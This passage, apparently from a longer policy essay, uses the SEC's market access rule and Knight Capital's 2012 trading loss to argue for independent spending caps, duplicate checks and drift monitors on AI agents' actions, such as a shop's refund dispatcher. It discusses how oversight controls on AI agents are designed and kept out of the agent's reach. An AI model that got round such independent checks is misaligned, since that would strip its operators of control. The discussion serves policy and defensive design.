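US law already requires automatic limits in stock trading. Before 2010, some stockbrokers let customers' trading software send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first. A software fault could place thousands of bad orders before anyone noticed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5.

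The rule requires brokers with market access to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer over a preset credit limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off for slowing its trades. A narrow exception lets another registered broker perform certain regulatory checks.

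A fault at the brokerage Knight Capital shows why a warning isn't enough. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's inadequate controls violated its market access rule and fined the company $12 million.

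Like the shop's dispatcher, the broker sits between the software that makes a decision and the system that carries it out. It checks each order independently of the customer's software. A dispatcher that did the same would reject a £4,000 refund caused by a misplaced decimal point, as well as a second refund for the same order.

A law based on the SEC rule would require spending caps and duplicate checks, but these would let most drift through because bad refunds are usually about the same size as valid ones. The shop would still need a drift monitor.

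The rule also works because a US exchange accepts orders only through registered brokers, which the SEC can inspect and fine. AI agents don't have to go through a regulated intermediary like this, and the company that runs the dispatcher may not have a regulator or even a defined role under the EU AI Act.

Exclusive control is the hardest part to copy. A broker sets a customer's credit limit partly because the broker may have to pay if the customer can't, but the gateway's operator has no such financial stake in the shop's refunds. A law for AI agents could instead require whoever runs the dispatcher to enforce the limits, while the application owner sets them and approves any change.
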